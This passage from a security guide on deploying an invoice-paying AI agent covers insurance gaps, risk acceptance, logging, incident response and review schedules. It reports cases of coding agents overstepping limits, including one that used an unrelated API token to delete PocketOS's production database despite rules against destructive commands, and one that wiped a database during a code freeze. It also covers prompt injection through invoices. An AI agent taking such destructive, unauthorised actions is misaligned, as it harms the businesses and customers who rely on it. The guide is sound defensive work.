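Disclosure is the hardest of these to fit into the calculation. A cap on payments doesn't limit it, a bank can't recall leaked data, and a single leak could contain every record the agent can read. The £8,000 figure excludes disclosure. The company can record how many people's details each component could disclose at once, instead of inventing a monetary value.

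The model that reads invoices could leak data only about whoever appears in one email and its attachment. The note-writing agent might be able to read every supplier's record. Showing its notes as plain text blocks one way for that data to leak, but there may be others the architect hasn't found. The company could avoid the risk by leaving the note-writing agent out, or reduce it by letting that agent read only the record of the supplier named on the invoice.

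### What insurers exclude in 2026

Managers should check whether the company's cyber policy covers the invoice system. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the entries where an insurer had taken any visible position on a threat, about 53% claimed to cover it, 27% were unclear and 20% excluded it. The paper treats the 53% as an upper limit because it relies on public material, including marketing pages.

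The clearest exclusions are in liability policies. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability cover by adding a standard clause drafted by Verisk. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and directors' liability cover, and Leung and colleagues judged that it excludes 39 of the 55 threats. A British company may have neither clause in its policies, but it should look for similar ones. How much these clauses exclude depends largely on the phrase "arising out of", which could exclude a loss in which AI played only a small part. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) predicts disputes over the new exclusions.

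For a stolen payment, cyber and crime policies matter more, and most of them still don't mention AI. An insurer that covers "unauthorized access" to a computer system could argue that the thief never gained access, because the company let strangers email its mailbox and its own software then made a valid payment request. A crime policy written for losses caused by deceived employees might not cover a loss caused by manipulated software. The law firm Fenwick reports in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* that insurers are adding AI exclusions to cyber and technology policies ahead of 2026 renewals. Because insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, a loss may end up covered by none of them.

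It can be unclear which insurance policy, if any, covers damage that an agent does without an attacker. Salangsang (2026) opens *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* with a case from April 2026, in which a coding agent deleted production databases at PocketOS Software. Insurers are still working out whether an autonomous AI system fits their definition of a cyber attacker, according to BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026). The insurer AXA XL has named four AI losses that would fall under different policies, including payment fraud with deepfakes and a data breach, but its report doesn't identify which policy would apply to each, as Hinton (2026) notes in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*.

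In an interview with Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Erin Kenneally argues that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it. She has a commercial reason to say so, because her company plans to supply insurers with evidence about AI risk. New standalone AI liability policies do exist, and PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* gives limits of $2 million to $50 million, with premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Liability cover usually pays for claims by other people, so it may not replace money stolen from the insured company itself.

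Insurance would add little protection against the capped theft. If the company has to pay the first £10,000 of each loss, the insurer would pay at most £10,000 of a £20,000 theft. At 0.4 successes a year, that averages at most £4,000 a year, so a higher premium would be worth paying only if the policy also covered other losses, such as claims after a data leak. A policy would be worth far more against a £400,000 theft, but an insurer would want to know why the account had no cap. Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* reports that insurers are looking at agents' permissions, monitoring and the safeguards before high-impact actions. Leung and colleagues advise fixing the design of an agent that has Willison's "lethal trifecta" before relying on insurance. They found no product that clearly covers or excludes the trifecta itself.

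A text that works against a popular model is also a problem for insurers, who rely on their customers not all suffering losses at once. The company can at least ask its broker to say in writing whether the policy would pay if nobody broke in but the system made a valid payment because of something in an email.

### A one-page acceptance record

The finance director's written decision should fit on one page. This draft assumes the system has passed the tests and the company has left out the note-writing agent.

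| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Automatic payment of supplier invoices for things already ordered, using the model version, prompt, code and payment rules named in the test report |
| Maximum completed effect | £5,000 in one payment and £20,000 in any 24 hours. The whole £400,000 if nobody notices for 20 working days |
| Losses to other people | Late payment to suppliers, and disclosure of one email and its attachment at a time |
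| Evidence | 150 different malicious invoices caused no wrong payment, so similar attacks probably succeed less than 2% of the time. The threshold, the cap and the supplier freeze worked when the tester replaced the model |
| Untested assumptions | Thieves send about 20 malicious invoices a year. Staff notice a wrong payment within one working day. Clerks always phone a number on file before changing bank details |
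| Conditions | Automatic payments run only in office hours. A clerk checks each day's payments by the next morning. The first wrong payment suspends the system. Only the finance director can raise a limit |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or earlier if a change to the system voids the acceptance |
| Signatory | The finance director, after the architect has cleared the release |

The untested assumptions are the most useful part of the page and the part people are most likely to leave out. The company can easily check one of them before anyone signs, by planting a harmless wrong payment and timing how long the clerk takes to find it. If the clerk takes a week, the £8,000 estimate should have been £40,000, and the finance director should refuse to sign.

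If the clerk finds it the next morning, the finance director could reasonably sign, because the expected loss is below the saving, the company could survive losing £20,000, and the decision expires in a few months. Another director with the same record could also reasonably decide that saving £20,000 of clerks' time isn't worth the worry, and have the system prepare payments for a person to release.

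### Objections to risk acceptance

One objection is that the arithmetic is falsely precise. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* acknowledges that there is too little historical data on AI to estimate likelihoods from. The company has no evidence to rule out either five malicious invoices a year with a 0.5% success rate, which would give an expected loss of £500, or 200 with a 2% success rate, which would give £80,000.

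For this reason, £8,000 shouldn't be treated as a forecast, but the calculation is still useful for comparing designs. Reducing the possible theft from £400,000 to £20,000 cuts the expected loss by 95%, whatever the number of invoices and the success rate. The cap doesn't depend on either guess. The finance director should first ask whether the company could survive the largest possible loss, and then consider the expected loss.

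Critics also say that a signature is weak evidence that the signer understands the risk. Someone who must renew acceptances for 40 agents every quarter signs 160 pages a year, and will probably skim them as developers skim permission prompts. NIST expects the official to keep talking to the assessors and the system's owner if the risk is still unclear. The invoice company could go further and have the finance director watch the tester steal money from the copy of the system with the cap switched off. The finance director would then explain, without notes, how £20,000 could leave the real account. This takes perhaps an hour, so a company with many agents should reserve it for those that can do serious harm.

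The objection about people who never agreed to the risk is harder to answer. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* gives, as one example of transference, warning users that they rely on a system's outputs at their own risk and must check them. That may be fair to an employee who can check the output. An electrician who emails an invoice hasn't chosen to use the system and can't inspect it, so a similar notice to suppliers would shift the loss onto them without reducing it. NIST requires the official to consider harm to individuals and other organisations, but those people and organisations still have no say in the decision.

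The finance director should therefore sign only for the company's own losses. Where suppliers could be hurt, the company should reduce the harm or put it right, for example by promising to pay a supplier promptly if the money went to a thief. Some risk to suppliers will remain, but clerks also lose invoices and mistype account numbers, so the company should compare how suppliers fare with the system to how they fared before it. If they fare worse, the company shouldn't accept that on their behalf just because the system saves clerks' time.

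Finally, there are some duties the finance director cannot waive. The toolkit's "eager" level for legal risk allows projects that would probably lose a court challenge, if the benefits are exceptional. This treats breaking the law as an acceptable trade-off. A sole trader keeps their rights over personal data even if a company has recorded a high appetite for risk. ISO/IEC 27001 is stricter, requiring organisations to identify their legal obligations and meet those that protect personal data.

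The company should have a lawyer check these duties, starting with data protection, before the record reaches the finance director. Where the law is unclear, the finance director can accept the risk that a court will disagree with the company's reading. If the lawyer finds a clear breach, the company has to change the system or not run it. A written record of the weaknesses may help the company show that it took security seriously, but it will also be evidence that the company knew about them.

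## Monitoring, incident response and repeated threat modelling

The finance director's acceptance assumes that somebody will notice a wrong payment within one working day. Whether anyone does depends on what the system records and who reads those records. The acceptance also covers only the version the tester attacked, and the company will start changing the system soon after release.

### What to log for each action

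OpenAI's minimum log for an agent covers everything from the person or department behind a task to the effect of each action. For a £1,200 invoice, the company could record six things.

| Field | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the task | The finance department's standing scope, set off by email 20,417 | Separates the authority for the payment from the stranger who prompted it |
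| Agent identity | The versions of the matching code, model and prompt | Shows whether a recent change could have caused the fault |
| Inputs | A reference to the stored email, and the six fields the model returned | Shows whether the error began in the invoice or in the model |
| Tool call | Pay £1,200 to supplier 4471 | Shows what the system attempted |
| Policy decision | Allowed, because it is below £5,000 and within the daily cap | Shows which rule the payment service applied |
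| Effect | The bank accepted the payment and returned a reference number | Shows what happened to the money |

Several components keep separate logs, so all entries for a task need the same task number. Without it, an investigator who finds a bad payment has to guess from the timestamps which email led to the payment. The tool call and its effect need separate entries because a payment service can send the money and then fail to return a confirmation.

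The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that tools may act outside what an agent's owner monitors. The clerk's daily check should therefore compare the payment log with the bank statement, which the matching code can't edit.

### Failed calls as an early warning

Attackers will probably have to refine an injection before it works, so David C suggests that failed tool or API calls could reveal an attack early. If an agent suddenly requests a tool it has no permission to use, it may be reading an injection that an attacker is still refining.

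The invoice-reading model has no tools, so the company should watch for failed checks instead, such as supplier numbers that don't exist, words in the amount field, and account numbers that differ from the supplier record. If 5% of the day's 100 invoices normally fail a check, 15 or more failures in a day would happen by chance about once in 30 years, provided each invoice failed independently. But real failures cluster, because a supplier's invoices may fail every check for a week after it changes their layout. Counting failures by sender and type makes it easier to tell a new layout from an attack.

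If a clerk replies to a thief that the account number doesn't match the company's records, the thief learns which check to get past next. This is another reason to phone the supplier rather than reply.

A low number of failed checks is weak evidence that a system is safe. A thief who practises on a copy of the system makes mistakes there, where the real system's monitoring doesn't record them, and an electrician who overstates hours never fails a check.

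### What logging costs

Logging the full model input at every step makes the logs grow faster than the agent's work, because the harness resends the whole context each time. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 tool calls and each adds 1,000 tokens. Logging every full input stores 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 20 million tokens, compared with 200,000 if only the new text is logged.

The Five Eyes agencies say agent logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes useful signals hard to find. They recommend storage-efficient logging. Recording only the new text at each step, plus a copy of any summary that replaces older history, saves space and still lets an investigator reconstruct what the model received.

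Protecting privacy in the logs is a harder problem. David C suggests that the log may need the model's full input and output, while OpenAI would log references and details of decisions and keep content to a minimum. An investigator can't identify an injection without the text, but a log of every invoice duplicates every sole trader's address and bank details. The invoice company can store each email once, in an archive that only investigators can open, and log a reference to it. The archived emails also need a deletion date, but 30 days would be too soon because a supplier who never got paid may take two months to complain.

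People can't review alerts as fast as an agent can act. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted files at that rate, about 466 a second. The Five Eyes agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. OpenAI proposes limiting automated responses to narrow containment actions that people have approved in advance, and leaving ambiguous incidents to human judgement.

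Attackers can also trigger an automatic response deliberately. If ten failed checks suspended all payments, anyone could stop the company paying its suppliers by sending ten bad invoices. Holding further invoices from that sender would do less damage. A second model could help sort the remaining alerts, but it would read the same hostile text, so it should be able to raise an alert's priority but not close alerts.

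### Responding to an incident

OpenAI counts any failure or misuse as an incident if it causes, or could plausibly cause, an unauthorised effect. This includes mistakes that involve no attacker and attacks that a control blocked.

Suppose the clerk's morning check finds a £4,200 payment to a supplier whose bank details changed the week before, and the supplier says the new account isn't theirs. The company responds in five steps.

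1. Stop the task. The operator halts the matching code and cancels the invoices waiting in its queue.
2. Revoke its authority. The IT security lead has the authorisation server stop issuing payment credentials and has the payment service reject those it has already issued.
3. Contain the affected tool. The payment service blocks every payment to that supplier, including any that a clerk makes by hand. Clerks check the other supplier records that changed recently.
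4. Repair the state. The finance director asks the bank to recall the money, a clerk restores the correct account details, and the company pays the real supplier.
5. Learn from it. The architect works out how the false details got into the record and updates the threat model, and the finance director decides when to restart.

OpenAI stresses that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. Suppose the matching code receives a five-minute credential at 10:00 and the operator halts the code at 10:01. The credential still works until 10:05, because many services check only its signature and expiry time and never contact the server that issued it. Until then, anyone else with a usable copy can request the payment.

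Revoking the credential leaves a different gap, because if the payment service accepted a request at 10:00, the instruction may already be on its way to the bank, which never sees the credential. Responders have to do both and then look for payments in transit.

They should also copy the logs and the record's edit history before repairing anything, since the repair may overwrite them. The model's output varies, so running the same invoice again may not reproduce the fault.

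For the last step, the Five Eyes agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), which applies the ideas behind STPA to incidents. The architect would ask which clerk changed the bank details, and also why it was so easy to change them without phoning the supplier.

Recovering data that an agent has destroyed depends on having a working backup. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, alexeyondata describes an agent that loaded an outdated record of a course platform's infrastructure in February 2026 and then ran a command that destroyed the live platform. The owner was watching and thought the command looked logical. The automated backups were deleted along with the database, and Amazon took 24 hours to restore a copy that the owner couldn't see. A program now restores the latest backup into a new database every night and runs a query to check that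 it works.

The UK government's code requires organisations to test their incident and recovery plans. OpenAI recommends running drills before an agent gets broad autonomy, including drills for a compromised capability and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The invoice company should time each drill until the payment service refuses a request, because halting the code is only the first step of the response.

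### A production database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Nobody attacked the company. Its founder, Crane, published an account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* later gave the version of events from Railway, which hosted the database.

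The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing routine work in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it found credentials that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and found an API token in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete anything in the account. The agent used it to delete the production volume with a single request, which took nine seconds.

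The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account, but Abdelwahab says customers could limit a token to a workspace, project or environment. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Those limits might not have been enough, because they restrict where a token works and not what it can do there. A token created to change domains in production could presumably still have deleted a volume there.

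Crane also published the agent's "confession", which stated that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An explanation a model writes afterwards may not describe what caused the action, so the recorded request is better evidence.

Crane says Cursor's rules and the project's own rules both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands. Fortune (2025) reported a similar failure at Replit, where an agent deleted a live database during a declared code freeze. A freeze is reliable only if the database rejects changes while the freeze is in effect.

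A delay before permanent deletion would have limited the damage at PocketOS. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately, so stopping the agent after nine seconds would not have saved any data. With the same delay in the API, the agent could still have caused an outage, but Crane, who contacted Railway within ten minutes, could have reversed the deletion. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced this change on 1 May. A token that permitted only domain changes would have blocked the request altogether, but customers have to choose the right limits for every token. The delay also protects customers who choose badly.

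Separating duties may also help. In the tests behind PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026), models acting alone broke live database clusters 13 times. In PostgresAI's alternative, one model drafts a change and tests it on a copy, a second model reviews it, and ordinary software applies it. This process blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 99.7% of safe ones. PostgresAI sells database tools and designed the benchmark, so it has an interest in the results. The process also missed one harmful change, which is a good reason to keep the delay as well.

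A bank payment is harder to undo, but the payment service could hold each automatic payment until the clerk checks it the next morning. Few suppliers would notice the extra day, and no money would be lost if the clerk caught a theft in time.

### When to repeat the threat model

Reviews on a fixed calendar are easy to audit, and they catch gradual changes that nobody thought to report. But if the developer changes the system the day after a quarterly review, about 6,000 invoices will pass through it before the next one. Providers also replace models quickly, so a company that reviews its system once a year could miss several upgrades.

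Reviews triggered by events happen when the risk changes, but only if someone recognises the event. A tool vendor, for example, may rewrite a tool's description without telling its customers. The invoice company should use both methods.

| Event | What the company repeats | When |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or permission | The map, and the search for dangerous combinations of tools | Before connecting it |
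| New data source | The five-step session on instructions and data | Before the model reads it |
| New model or prompt | The old attacks, and a round of new ones | Before the switch |
| Higher limit or wider autonomy | The whole threat model and the finance director's acceptance | Before the change |
| Incident or near miss | Every threat entry that relies on the control that failed | Before restarting, or within five working days if nothing stopped |
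| Newly published attack | A check of whether it could work here, and a test if so | Within five working days |
| No known change | A comparison of the map with the live system | Every quarter |
| No known change | A new threat model, drawn from scratch with an outsider | Every year |

The first quarterly review should finish before the acceptance expires on 31 March 2027. Most reviews will be short. For example, if the developer corrects a spelling mistake in the prompt, rerunning the stored attacks and a few new ones may take an hour. The developer would soon stop reporting small edits if each one required a two-day workshop.

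Published attacks are the easiest trigger to miss because nothing inside the company changes. The architect needs time each week to read about them, and should first check whether each attack defeats a control or only fools a model. A new way to fool models barely affects the £20,000 cap, but a flaw in the payment service's software might remove it.

### What official guidance leaves open

The UK code and its European counterpart from ETSI require threat modelling to be repeated when a setting changes. They only recommend "regular reviews and updates", and neither defines "regular". They also recommend that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again.

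The Five Eyes agencies call for regular outside reviews of privileged systems and for risk models that keep up with attackers, but they don't specify an interval. ISO/IEC 27001 lets each organisation set its own interval.

Some related documents do give review intervals. Sotiropoulos suggests that large organisations review AI security training material at least once a year. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells model providers to conduct assessments "at least annually and after significant changes". Neither is an official interval for an agent's threat model, so the quarterly and yearly reviews above are the company's own choice. The UK code recommends that developers document a suggested review frequency, so customers have good grounds to ask a supplier for one.

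The texts leave companies to decide which changes are major. A supplier may call a new model a minor update, even though it could invalidate months of testing at the invoice company.

### Widening and narrowing autonomy

The Five Eyes agencies recommend phased deployment, in which operators give an agent more access and independence as they come to understand it, and less after failures. The invoice company could use three stages.

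| Stage | What the system may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Record what it would pay, while clerks pay invoices as before | No wrong payment among 2,000 proposed, and few enough referrals to save time |
| Limited | Pay up to £500 an invoice and £5,000 a day | Six weeks in which clerks find every planted error by the next morning, and a successful response drill |
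| Full | Pay up to £5,000 an invoice and £20,000 in any 24 hours | Any wider stage needs a new threat model and a new acceptance |

The shadow stage takes about four weeks. Clerks decide each payment without seeing the system's answer, so the comparison isn't skewed by people approving whatever appears on the screen. If the system makes no errors in 2,000 payments, its error rate is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for the 150 test attacks. That could still mean 36 wrong payments a year. An error-free run also doesn't show how the system would handle thieves, who may not have tried yet, so the attack tests remain necessary.

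OpenAI adds that before an agent's autonomy expands, the security team should know exactly what new authority it gains and confirm that monitoring and recovery can handle it. A thief could take four times as much in a day in the full stage as in the limited stage, so the clerk's check has to be working before the limit rises.

Events that should move the system back a stage include a planted error that nobody finds, a day when no clerk does the check, and a newly published attack that works on the test copy. A confirmed wrong payment suspends automatic payments altogether. Any operator should be able to narrow the system's autonomy immediately, but only the finance director should be able to restore it.

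Going back to manual payment or an earlier version of the system requires people and software that the company may no longer have. Paying every invoice by hand takes five hours a day, so if the company has cut the clerks' hours, it will be tempted to leave a faulty system running. The Five Eyes agencies recommend keeping a version that the company can return to. The provider may have retired the old model by then, so the company should check the model's retirement date before relying on that version.

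### When the process becomes a formality

A threat model that stays the same while the system changes is a warning sign. The UK code recommends keeping an audit log of changes to prompts and model settings, and an auditor can compare the dates in that log with those in the threat model. If the prompts changed eleven times in a year and the threat model had no new entries, that would suggest nobody was reviewing it.

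An exception that never expires weakens a control that the documentation still lists. Suppose the finance director lets one supplier skip the purchase order check during a busy December. If ending the exception depends on a reminder in someone's calendar, it may still apply in June. The payment service should remove it automatically on the agreed date, so that keeping it requires a new decision.

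Other easily found signs include a control whose owner has left the company, clerks who close every alert within seconds, and response drills that always take place on a quiet day with a week's notice. An auditor can pick one threat entry at random and ask its owner to demonstrate the control that day on the test copy. If the owner can only produce last year's test report, they don't know whether the control still works.
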